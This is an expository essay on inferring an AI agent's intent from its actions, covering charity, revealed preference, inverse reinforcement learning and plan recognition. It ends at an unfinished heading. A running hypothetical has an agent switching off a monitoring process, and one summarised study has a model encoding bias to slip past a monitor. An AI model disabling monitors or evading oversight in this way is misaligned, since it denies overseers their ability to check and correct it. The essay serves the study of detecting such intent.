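# Inferring an AI Agent's Intent from Its Actions with Minimal Assumptions

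## What it means to infer an agent's intent from its actions

Inferring an agent's intent means working out what it was trying to bring about from a record of what it did. In AI safety, the agent is usually a program that carries out tasks for a user, and the observer (a person or another program) infers its aims to check them against a rule. But many aims fit the same actions, so the observer has to assume something about how the agent thinks to choose among them.

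Suppose an AI agent has to run a job on a computer where a monitoring process records the agent's activity. The job takes 10 minutes with the monitor on and 6 with it off. The agent switches the monitor off. Perhaps it wanted to finish quickly or to work unmonitored. It may also have read a line in its instructions as an order to switch the monitor off, and obeyed.

A formula makes the first two possibilities easier to compare. Suppose the agent values an outcome at

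−w × minutes, plus m if the monitor is off, with w ≥ 0.

Here w is the value the agent puts on saving a minute, and m is the value it puts on being unmonitored, which may be positive, zero or negative. Leaving the monitor on is worth −10w and switching it off is worth −6w + m. An agent that knows both times and always takes the option it values more will switch the monitor off only if 4w + m ≥ 0. That condition holds for w = 1 and m = 0, an agent in a hurry that is indifferent to the monitor. It also holds for w = 0 and m = 1, an agent that cares only about escaping the monitor, and for w = 1 and m = −3, an agent that would rather have the monitor on but cares more about saving four minutes. To represent obedience, we would have to add a value for doing what the user asks and a belief that the user asked for this. With those added, w and m could both be zero.

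A safety constraint is a condition that an agent's aims or actions must satisfy. If the constraint here is that the agent must place no positive value on being unmonitored (m ≤ 0), the agent in a hurry satisfies it and the one escaping the monitor violates it, even though the evidence about both agents is the same.

### The parts of an explanation

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does, or the probability of each action it might take, in every situation, including those the observer never sees. "Switch the monitor off whenever it slows the job" and "always switch it off" are different policies, and the single action above is consistent with both. A *reward function*, or utility function, expresses numerically what the observer thinks the agent wants. The formula with particular values of w and m filled in is one example.

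In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a *planner* as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner represents all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π when p(R) = π. For example, an agent with w = 1 and m = −5 should leave the monitor on, because switching it off has a reward of 4 − 5 = −1. But if its planner considers only minutes, the agent switches the monitor off.

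The *world model* is the set of beliefs about causes and effects that the observer attributes to the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann include false beliefs in the planner, along with other human failings, which suits their purpose. It helps to keep beliefs separate when judging intent, because an agent that mistakes the monitor for a leftover process from an earlier job may still reason flawlessly from that false belief.

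*Intent* covers the outcomes an agent acts to bring about. A *foreseen side effect* is an outcome the agent expects but does not act to bring about. The agent with w = 1 and m = 0 knows that the monitor will be off, but that knowledge does not make "monitor off" one of its aims. Chalmers (2025) makes a related distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where he says that a system that believes a dangerous outcome has occurred differs greatly from one that has that outcome as a goal, although both represent the same outcome. A natural test for telling an aim from a side effect is whether the agent would still switch the monitor off if doing so saved no time.

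An action may also have no intent behind it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a language model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which decided on the loans. The training data rewarded bias in favour of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants of disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which got the bias past the monitor. It might have planned to conceal the information, or it might equally have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities, with no view about the monitor. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training environment was so narrow, but that only further investigation could settle the question. The agent in the monitor example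 could likewise have a trained habit of killing background processes, in which case no values of w and m describe why it acted.

A description of an action can already assume an intent. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) distinguishes raw behaviour, such as fingers moving along certain paths, from behaviour described partly by its purpose, such as signing a cheque. "The agent terminated a process" is raw in his sense, whereas "the agent evaded oversight" assumes the intent we are trying to infer.

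### Where the principle of charity comes from

Philosophers faced a version of this problem before AI agents existed, and their standard answer, the principle of charity, began as advice to translators. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs by and a speaker says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", and more observation of the same kind doesn't help because the linguist never sees one without the other. Quine advised translators to avoid translations that make the speaker contradict himself or talk nonsense, because a bad translation is more likely than a very silly speaker.

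Donald Davidson, Quine's student, argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter cannot begin with detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs, and so has to work out beliefs and meanings together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives his example of a woman who calls emeralds blue. She may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson held that no fact about the world settles which reading is correct; the interpreter picks one and applies it consistently. A monitor faces the same problem with aims in place of meanings, because an odd aim with true beliefs and an ordinary aim with a false belief can produce the same action.

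Lewis set the problem in its most general form and gave it the name *radical interpretation*, after Davidson. Imagine a man, Karl, about whom the interpreter knows every physical fact and nothing else. Solve for his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis was not offering a method for getting to know people. He wanted to know what, in the facts, makes one answer right. He listed six constraints, four of which concern language. The other two matter here:

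- The *Rationalization Principle* requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. In the language of decision theory, the option he takes should have the highest expected utility by his own lights. The inequality 4w + m ≥ 0 is this principle applied to one choice, for an agent certain of both running times.
- The *Principle of Charity* requires that Karl believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire, as the interpreter judges these things. Lewis softened it with an allowance for understandable error. If Karl's evidence would have misled the interpreter too, the interpreter should attribute the mistake to him.

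Lewis expected some looseness to remain, because no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly and different compromises give different answers. But he refused to accept that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly. He wrote that a proof of that would only show that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints. He presents this as an article of faith, labeled "Credo", and the rest of the subject gives considerable reason to doubt it.

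Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added two ideas that carry over well to AI. The first is that the interpreter should interpret Karl's kind as well as Karl. A defective pocket calculator can be in the state that stores a certain number because of the role that state plays in calculators of that model generally, even if it doesn't play that role in the defective one. For an AI agent, the obvious kind is other runs of the same model. The second idea is that when several interpretations do equally well, the interpreter may keep only what they agree on. For the monitor, they agree only that 4w + m ≥ 0, and even that holds only if the observer already takes the agent to be competent and well informed.

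### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett turned the principle of charity into a method of prediction, which he called the *intentional stance*. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and then what desires it ought to have given its situation, and expects it to do whatever serves those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, says the predictor should start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as needed. By default, the agent is assumed to believe the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. Attributing a false belief, or a bizarre or self-destructive desire, requires a special explanation of how it arose. Dennett thought that if this strategy reliably predicts much of an object's behaviour, the object really has beliefs, and there is nothing further to discover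 about whether it does.

That standard works better for prediction than for safety. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) points out that predicting someone's behaviour differs from finding out what they want. A machine could predict human behaviour perfectly while treating every human as fully rational, and on his view it would not be wrong, since attributing preferences is a stance an observer takes for some purpose. The practical problem remains even if one rejects that view. On the computer in the example, "wants speed" and "wants to be unmonitored" predict the same behaviour every day. They predict different behaviour only on a machine where the monitor doesn't slow the agent down, and the observer may never have seen the agent use one.

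### How much charity

In *Rationality and Charity*, the philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett (1983) argue that their colleagues had become far too charitable. They rank principles of charity in five levels of strictness, from a warning not to assume in advance that people are irrational to a ban on ever finding them so. Against the strict levels, they cite experiments on reasoning. In one, subjects thought a lopsided share of male births was no more likely at a hospital with 15 births a day than at one with 45, although small samples tend to stray further from the average. People make this error regularly, and an interpreter who must explain it away learns nothing about how they reason.

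Thagard and Nisbett defend the middle level. An observer may call someone irrational, but only with an empirically justified account of what the person is doing when they depart from the norm. They concede that the case for charity is strongest for choices, as opposed to inferences, because so many beliefs and desires lie behind a choice that some hidden one might always justify it. When subjects bet badly in experiments, for example, critics replied that the subjects were maximising amusement or self-esteem instead of money. Thagard and Nisbett accept such a desire only if independent evidence supports it. The same caution applies to m, because an observer can make almost any interference with a monitor look rational by assuming a strong enough taste for being unmonitored.

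### Two kinds of charity, and where they conflict

Davidson wrote, in a line Lewis quotes, that the interpreter should try to find the other person "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". This involves two separate kinds of charity. *Charity about competence* means preferring explanations on which the agent is rational and well informed. *Charity about aims* means preferring explanations on which the agent meant no harm. Lewis's Rationalization Principle and the half of his Principle of Charity about beliefs belong to the first kind, and the half about desires belongs to the second. An interpreter can apply both when someone does something sensible and harmless.

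To explain a harmful act, an observer has to presume either that the agent is competent or that its aims are good. Suppose the user needed the monitor's record for an audit, and now there is none. An observer who presumes competence reasons that the agent knew what the monitor was for and understood its instructions, so it either wanted the monitor off or cared less about the user's wishes than about four minutes. Either way the act is *misalignment*, because the agent knew that it went against the user's intent and did it anyway. An observer who presumes good aims reasons that the agent cannot have known this. It must have misread a sentence or taken the monitor for a stray process, which makes the act a *mistake*.

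The intentional stance tends to make harm look deliberate because it presumes knowledge. In Dennett's example, someone stands by, awake and sighted, while another person loads a gun, and later says "I didn't know the gun was loaded." Observers don't believe it. Thagard and Nisbett saw a moral problem with this presumption. If people's reasoning never fails, those who injure others must do so out of self-interest, and observers blame their character when a failure of intellect might explain the harm equally well. But Dennett requires a special explanation for detrimental desires as well as for false beliefs, so his method doesn't clearly settle which to attribute when an observer must choose between them.

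Thagard and Nisbett's middle level helps because it requires the observer to explain an error before alleging one. The observer could not just say "the agent slipped up," but could say "the instructions told it to stop background processes, and it counted the monitor as one," if the instructions did contain that line. On its own, though, this rule makes bad intent comparatively easy to allege, because it applies only to findings of error. The observer should therefore need the same kind of support before setting m above zero, just as Thagard and Nisbett required support before crediting bettors with a love of amusement.

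Charity about aims is also harder to justify for AI systems than for people. Lewis could presume that Karl's basic values roughly match the interpreter's because common sense about human beings, which he thought very well confirmed, supports that presumption. Nobody has comparable common sense about trained programs.

### What an observer can assume, and how little

An observer cannot infer an agent's intent without making assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a suitable planner can turn any reward function into any policy, so actions alone cannot rule out any aim. They call the assumptions an observer must add "normative assumptions" because no amount of observation can supply them. These assumptions come in four main kinds, and "minimal" means something different for each.

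| Assumption about | A demanding version | A minimal version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rationality | The agent always takes the option worth most to it | The agent takes the better option more often than the worse one |
| Simplicity | The explanation with the shortest description is the true one | Among explanations that fit equally well, the shorter is the better bet |
| Beliefs | The agent knows everything relevant about its situation | The agent believes what its own evidence would have taught it |
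| Good will | The agent never means harm | The agent meant no harm unless specified evidence shows otherwise |

Under the minimal version of the beliefs assumption, an observer should credit the agent with knowing that the job takes 6 minutes when unmonitored only if the agent had seen such a run or could tell some other way. The simplicity assumption requires a language in which to measure an explanation's length, although it looks the most modest of the four because it seems to require no opinion about the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann note that an explanation's complexity can differ between two languages by an arbitrarily large constant.

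An observer cannot reduce all four at once and still reach a verdict. If the agent only tends to take the better option, switching the monitor off is evidence that 4w + m ≥ 0 but does not prove it. The observer must then rely more on good will or simplicity, watch the agent for longer, or accept a wide set of possible intents. People who study the problem disagree about which of the four to give up, and their disagreement comes down to three questions.

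Can an observer tell from actions alone, even a great many of them, whether an agent has a bad aim, a false belief or a faulty planner? How should the observer check an inferred intent against a constraint such as m ≤ 0 when only some of the intents that fit the record satisfy it? And what does evidence beyond actions add? Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to work from, while Lewis's had every physical fact about Karl, a situation Lewis called unreal. Chalmers observes that it is much less unreal for AI, where researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of a system's computations. They can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. But he adds that they do not yet have a broad and reliable way to infer the system's goals from any of this.

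## The view that choices reveal goals if the agent is assumed competent

An observer who wants to make only one assumption about an agent has good reason to assume that it is competent. If an agent's actions don't tend to serve its aims, they aren't evidence about those aims. An observer who assumes competence can stay neutral on what the agent wants, including whether it wants to do harm. The observer can also detect when the assumption is wrong in some cases, because some sets of choices fit no stable aim.

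### What consistent choices prove

Economists have worked on this since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed studying shoppers' preferences through their purchases. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the first at least as much. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, studied the harder problem of when a whole series of purchases fits a single utility function, and in 1967 he published the theorem that solves it.

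Bundle A is *revealed preferred* to bundle B if the agent bought A when B cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases leads from A to B. Purchases satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if the agent never buys B when a bundle revealed preferred to B is strictly cheaper. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, express this condition as the absence of any cycle of revealed preferences that contains a strict one, where the agent bought a bundle that cost strictly more than the alternative. Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when every one of them is the best the agent could afford under some utility function on which it always wants a little more of something. Without that last requirement, a utility function that values all bundles equally would fit any set of purchases.

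Checking the condition takes only arithmetic, as Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains. For each purchase t, the observer looks for a utility level u_t and a positive number λ_t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at those prices).

If such numbers exist, a utility function exists too. Here is a case where they don't. An agent buys processor hours and units of storage on two days:

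| Day | Price of an hour | Price of a unit | The agent buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 3 | 1 | 8 hours, 1 unit | 25 | 20 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 5 hours, 5 units | 10 | 9 |

On Monday the agent could have chosen Tuesday's bundle with 5 to spare, so it must strictly prefer Monday's. But on Tuesday it could have chosen Monday's bundle with 1 to spare, so it must also strictly prefer Tuesday's. Afriat's inequalities for these choices are u_Tue − u_Mon ≤ −5λ_Mon and u_Mon − u_Tue ≤ −λ_Tue. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −5λ_Mon − λ_Tue, which no positive λ_Mon and λ_Tue satisfy.

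The observer can still treat the agent as approximately rational, because Tuesday's purchase wasted only a tenth of the money. Afriat's efficiency index measures how much waste the observer has to allow. A purchase counts as evidence of a preference only if the alternative cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent, and the index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the contradiction disappears. Tuesday's bundle cost 0.8 of Monday's spending, and Monday's bundle cost 0.9 of Tuesday's. For any e below 0.9, Tuesday's purchase stops counting, so the index is 0.9. The observer can preserve the agent's rationality while assuming the least waste by supposing that it prefers Monday's bundle and overlooked a 10 percent saving on Tuesday.

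Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if an alternative cost exactly as much as the agent spent, but he proves that this almost never happens when the tester draws prices at random. Other indices avoid this problem by measuring how much money an adversary could extract by trading with the agent, but a tiny change in a purchase can change their values abruptly.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to a language model in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5, an early chat model, budgets to divide in four areas: risk, timing, sharing with others, and food. The average index was above 0.997 in every area, which Andrews reports is higher than people score in comparable experiments. He adds that the tests used only two goods and few budgets, so there were few chances for contradictions to appear. He also cites Wen's finding that telling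 a model to play a role such as "economist" makes its choices much less consistent. An observer therefore shouldn't expect one utility function to fit choices an agent made in different roles.

When choices pass the consistency test, many utility functions fit them. These functions all match the comparisons that the purchases revealed, as *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) sets out, but may differ on everything else. Consistency also doesn't make an aim acceptable. Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

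### From a policy back to a reward

A shopper's purchase on Monday does not usually change what is for sale on Tuesday. An agent carrying out a task makes choices that determine which choices it faces next. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, dealt with this case. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the best policy. Ng and Russell started with a policy, assumed that it was the best one, and characterised every reward function for which that would be true. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the derivation, which takes three steps:

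1. Give every state s an unknown reward R(s). The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, so V = R + γP_πV. Here P_π contains the probabilities of moving from state to state under the observed policy, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
2. Solve for the values: V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The values depend linearly on the unknown rewards.
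3. Require that no other action a would lead to better states on average, so P_πV ≥ P_aV. Substituting the second step gives (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every a.

The reward for the current state drops out of the third step because the agent collects it whatever it does next. This leaves a list of linear inequalities, and every R that satisfies them belongs to the feasible set, which contains all intents compatible with the observations. For the agent that switched off the monitor, with w its value for a saved minute and m its value for being unmonitored, the list reduces to the familiar 4w + m ≥ 0, or m ≥ −4w. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequalities, since it makes every policy optimal.

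Observers who need a single answer have to add a tie-breaker. The classic one selects the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Doubling every reward doubles the margin, so the observer must also cap the rewards or penalise large ones. A later variant, *maximum margin planning*, which Oh also covers, requires a wider margin over paths that differ more from the demonstrated one, and it allows shortfalls but penalises them.

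The monitor example shows that the tie-breaker can determine which motives the observer infers. Switching off beats leaving on by 4w + m. Suppose the observer lets w range from 0 to 1 and m from −1 to 1. The margin is widest at w = 1 and m = 1, so the observer concludes that the agent partly wanted to escape the monitor, which violates the safety constraint m ≤ 0. Nothing in the agent's behaviour supports that conclusion. The observer infers the extra motive only because it would make the choice more clearly correct. If the observer subtracts a penalty of 2 for each unit by which w or m differs from zero, the result is w = 1 and m = 0, which satisfies the constraint.

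An engineer who only wants a machine to copy an expert can tolerate this. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's reward function, even though it may never recover that function. But checking whether an agent's aims are safe requires the function itself, or at least the sign of m.

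### Allowing for noise

Exact optimality also fails as an assumption when an agent's choices vary. Suppose the agent faces the same job ten times and switches the monitor off in eight of the runs. An agent that always takes the option worth more to it would sometimes switch the monitor off and sometimes leave it on only if the two options were worth exactly the same, which requires 4w + m = 0. The observer would have to accept this coincidence and still couldn't explain the eight to two split.

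Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to model such variation without inventing reasons for it. The observer lists features of the agent's possible paths, such as how long each takes, and computes their averages over the paths the agent actually took. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce those averages. The observer picks the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, because any other would favour some paths for reasons that the averages don't supply. Maximising entropy subject to the averages yields a distribution with a simple form:

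P(path) ∝ exp(θ · features of the path).

The weights θ act as the reward function. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and a path becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls. In the ten runs, jobs took 6.8 minutes on average and the monitor was off in eight runs. With only two possible paths, those averages fix the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy rule starts to matter when an agent has thousands of possible paths.

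Applied to single actions, the same form gives the standard model of *noisily rational* choice:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)).

Q(s, a) is the value to the agent of taking action a in state s, including what it expects to follow, and β is its degree of rationality. At β = 0 the agent picks at random. As β grows it takes the best action ever more reliably, and exact optimality is the limit. For the monitor, dividing the probability of switching off by the probability of leaving on gives exp(β(4w + m)). Eight runs to two make that ratio 4, so

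β(4w + m) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

This is one equation for three unknowns. The three agents that fitted a single switch-off all still fit. The one in a hurry (w = 1, m = 0) fits with β ≈ 0.35, and the other two (w = 0, m = 1 and w = 1, m = −3) fit with β ≈ 1.39. The 1.39 is also uncertain, since an agent that chose by tossing a fair coin would have about a 5 percent chance of switching off at least eight times in ten.

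The assumption of competence becomes more useful when the choices vary. Suppose that on a second job the monitor costs only one minute, and the agent switches it off in three runs of ten. Then β(w + m) = ln(3/7) ≈ −0.85. Subtracting this from the first equation gives 3βw ≈ 2.23, so βw ≈ 0.74 and βm ≈ −1.59. The observer still doesn't know β, but as long as it is positive, m must be negative, and the agent satisfies the constraint. This is the best argument for the view. An observer who assumes only that the agent tends to take the better option, and that w, m and β stay the same from one job to the next, can get a verdict about its aims from twenty actions without presuming good will. (Sampling error matters here too, and twenty runs would be too few for a verdict anyone should rely on.)

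### Inferring goals from plans

The formula for noisy choice assigns a probability to every action given a goal, so an observer can use Bayes' rule to work backwards:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal).

The first factor on the right is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave the goal before watching. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2005) proposed in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* that people infer each other's goals in roughly this way, and called it *inverse planning*. They tested the idea on 16 people who watched an animated mouse run through a box to a piece of cheese. In one condition the mouse always took a fairly direct route. In the other it always passed through a particular unmarked spot, wherever it started. The first run was identical in both conditions and passed through the spot, so it fitted both "get the cheese" and "get the cheese by way of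 that spot".

After each run, observers rated which of two routes the mouse would take from a new starting place. Everyone began by expecting the direct route. Those who kept seeing detours became more confident with every run that the mouse would make another. The model reproduced this gradual shift once the researchers had fitted the scale that converts its odds into ratings. Its prior favoured simple goals, but the detours slowly outweighed that prior because they are improbable for a mouse that only wants cheese. In simulations modelled on experiments with infants, the model attributed no special goal to a curved path when an obstacle explained the curve, and for the monitor, the four minutes are the equivalent of that obstacle.

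Baker and colleagues assumed that the agent knows the best route and sometimes steps off it. Real agents also make bad plans and carry them out faithfully. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built at MIT that models bad planning as well. It represents the agent as a planner that searches ahead for a limited and random number of steps, commits to the most promising partial plan, carries it out and then plans again. The observing program keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program extends each plan by a few steps, gives more weight to the hypotheses that match what happened, and replaces those that don't. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the system's designers, said in MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* that an observer does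 not need to think further ahead than the agent does.

This lets the program recognise a goal that the agent fails to reach. In a maze where each key opens one door, an agent uses its only key on the first door to a blue gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two more keys first. It can no longer reach the gem, but the program still correctly infers that the blue gem was its goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the program on ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, and found that its estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight people, compared with 0.51 for a baseline that assumed noisy actions. The baseline did badly partly because it treated an agent's retraced steps as noise, while people recognised that the agent had changed its plan.

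They then measured accuracy in four simulated settings, counting how often the program ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the agent's path:

| Setting | Possible goals | MIT system | Noisy-action baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi picking up a passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% |
| Maze with keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% |
| Blocks that spell a word | 5 | 91% | 56% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% |

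The baseline scored low largely because it has to work out a full policy for every goal, and only the taxi setting was small enough for it to do so properly. A version that received the agents' complete paths in advance beat the MIT system in all four settings at this stage, but an observer watching live could not use it. The MIT system also handled agents it was not built to model. On paths that five people produced, it ranked the right goal first 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent with the blocks.

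Accuracy here means picking the right goal from a list that contains it. In the server setting, all 20 goals on the list are sets of attacks, such as vandalism or data theft. The program can identify which attack is under way, but it cannot recognize an administrator doing maintenance. Similarly, an observer of the monitor example who listed only "work unmonitored to steal data" and "work unmonitored to hide an error" could not infer any other goal, however well they reasoned.

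### Learning an agent's habits

In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) go further and drop the assumption that deviations from the best plan are random or come from limited planning. Their example is a person who leaves home for either the grocery store or work. Two routes to the store are equally short, but this person always takes the one through a park to the north. If the person walks east, an observer who assumes only efficient behaviour can't tell which destination the person is heading for, while one who knows the habit infers that it is work.

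GRAIL learns such habits from demonstrations. For each candidate goal, it trains a policy to imitate past behaviour directed at that goal, including detours. Given the start of a new path, it compares each policy's predicted actions with the observed ones and selects the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error. All three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly in a two-goal grid world built to mimic the park example, with 20 to 40 percent of the path visible. The comparison method, which uses reinforcement learning to learn ideal behaviour for each goal, scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1.

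When agents instead wasted time by turning around before each action, and there were six possible goals, GRAIL's simplest version scored 0.84 with 30 percent of the path visible, against 0.57 for the comparison method. With perfectly efficient agents, the comparison method scored 0.87 and GRAIL's simplest version 0.79, although another version of GRAIL reached 0.92. Assuming ideal behaviour therefore still helps when the agent is close to ideal.

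But GRAIL needs demonstrations labelled with the goal behind them, seven per goal in the grid world. Elhadad and colleagues could supply these because they scripted the agents. To apply the method to the monitor, someone would need labelled examples of this agent switching monitors off to save time and of it doing so to escape notice, but the observer does not know which examples are which. The method is better at recognizing known intents in new actions than at discovering an intent nobody has identified.

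### Explaining odd actions by false beliefs

An observer can also assume that the agent reasons well from false beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, suppose that a person who performs badly in the real world may be acting almost optimally in the world as they imagine it. For example, a driver who skids on ice wanted to stay on the road but braked as if it were dry.

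Their model is noisy choice with one change. The agent still picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and β disappears into the scale of the rewards. The values satisfy

Q(s, a) = the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) over next states s′, with V(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)).

Earlier methods took that average using the true probabilities of each next state. Reddy and colleagues instead use the probabilities the agent believes, written T(s′ | s, a). They estimate T by observing the agent on tasks with known rewards and finding the T that makes its actions most likely. Then they hold T fixed and infer the agent's goals on new tasks.

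A single training task isn't enough, because any action looks sensible if the agent believes that everything it does will take it straight to its target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different rewards, so that no such belief can explain the agent's actions in all of them. They can also assume that the agent's beliefs are close to the truth, by treating each odd action as an attempt at some action that is really available. Both measures made the recovered beliefs more accurate in simulation, although the second helped only when the agent's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

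In one simulation by Reddy and colleagues, an agent with badly wrong beliefs moved around a grid. A standard method failed to learn the agent's reward function when it assumed the agent's beliefs were true, but succeeded when given the beliefs the researchers had recovered. Another method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together without any tasks of known reward, did better than chance but much worse than the standard method with recovered beliefs. Reddy and colleagues connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that observing an agent's actions isn't enough to separate its rationality from its rewards.

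They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program inferred that they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. It then helped them by working out where each keypress would have taken the craft in the slower game and choosing the action that would bring it there in the real one. With this help, their rate of successful landings rose significantly and they crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is indirect evidence that the program had inferred their beliefs correctly, since nobody can directly observe what a player believes about gravity.

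If a competent agent switches the monitor off, believing this will save d minutes, then dw + m ≥ 0. An agent with w = 1 and m = −5 should leave the monitor on, but if it falsely believes the job would take one minute unmonitored, then d = 9 and switching the monitor off is the right choice given that belief. The observer should want to see the agent make the same mistake on other jobs before attributing the belief to it.

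Those other jobs require the observer to already know what the agent wants. A volunteer whom researchers ask to land between two flags is almost certainly trying to do so. But the observer may not know whether an AI agent has adopted the aim its user gave it. If the observer wrongly assumes that it has, the method will treat whatever the agent did in pursuit of another aim as the result of false beliefs.

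## The view that the simplest goal should be preferred

Many intents usually fit an agent's actions, even if we assume the agent is competent. One way to choose among them is to prefer the one with the shortest description. An agent that walks the shortest route to a door a hundred times may want to reach the door, or it may want to make exactly those hundred journeys. Both goals fit its actions perfectly, but describing the second requires listing every journey, so this rule selects the first.

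### Explaining actions with the fewest plans

Programs that recognise plans already used a rule of this kind in the 1980s. Henry Kautz and James Allen proposed in 1986 that an observer should explain actions by the fewest top-level plans, meaning plans that are not steps in a larger one. Kautz developed this idea in logic in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991).

The observer starts with a list of plans and their steps. Kautz's example has four plans: hiking (go to the woods), hunting (get a gun, go to the woods), robbing a bank (get a gun, go to a bank) and cashing a cheque (go to a bank). If someone gets a gun, the observer assumes that every action belongs to some plan on the list, and concludes that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank. The assumption is needed because the list alone doesn't rule out other reasons for getting a gun.

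Then the person goes to a bank. This could be one robbery, or a hunting trip plus a separate errand to cash a cheque. Kautz's rule selects the robbery because it explains the actions with one plan instead of two. If the observer learns that no robbery is taking place, the rule selects the hunting trip and the errand instead. When several explanations tie for the fewest plans, the observer concludes only what they have in common.

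This conclusion should worry anyone who monitors AI agents. Many people own guns and use banks, but very few of them rob banks. Harmful plans often combine steps that also occur separately in innocent ones, so an observer who prefers the explanation with the fewest plans will tend to mistake two innocent plans for one harmful plan. For example, an agent that compresses a folder of customer records and later connects to an outside server may be making a backup and then checking for updates. If the observer's list of possible plans includes a data theft plan with those two steps, Kautz's rule would lead the observer to conclude that the agent is stealing data.

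Kautz acknowledged that a probabilistic method has an advantage here because it can treat some plans as more likely than others from the start. His own method also assumes that the agent makes no errors and that the observer's list is complete.

### Putting a price on each assumption

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. *Cost-based abduction* gives each assumption a cost and adds up the costs instead of counting plans. The observer accepts the set of assumptions that explains the observation at the lowest total cost. In an example from *A linear constraint satisfaction approach to cost-based abduction*, a house is dark and quiet. The possible assumptions are that nobody is home (cost 7), that there is nothing worth watching on television (6), that there is a blackout (10) and that the radio is playing bad songs (3). Nobody being home explains both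 the darkness and the silence at a cost of 7, so the observer accepts that assumption. Bad songs and bad television would cost 9 together and wouldn't explain why the lights are off.

The result depends on how the costs are assigned. In *Probabilistic Semantics for Cost Based Abduction*, Charniak and Shimony (1990) proved that, under a suitable interpretation of the costs, the explanation with the lowest total cost is also the most probable one in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of events depend on other events. For example, if the assumptions are independent and an assumption with probability p has a cost of −log₂ p, adding the costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

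Scoring plans this way changes the result in the bank example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a given day about one person in a million robs a bank, one in 128 goes hunting and one in 16 cashes a cheque. The robbery then scores about 20 bits, hunting 7 and cashing a cheque 4. The two errands total 11 bits, 9 fewer than the robbery, so the innocent explanation is about 2⁹, or 512, times as probable, even though it contains more plans.

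An observer could use records to estimate how likely a bank customer is to have a particular goal. Nobody has comparable records of how often AI agents want to escape monitoring, so an observer needs another source to estimate how likely an agent's goals are.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

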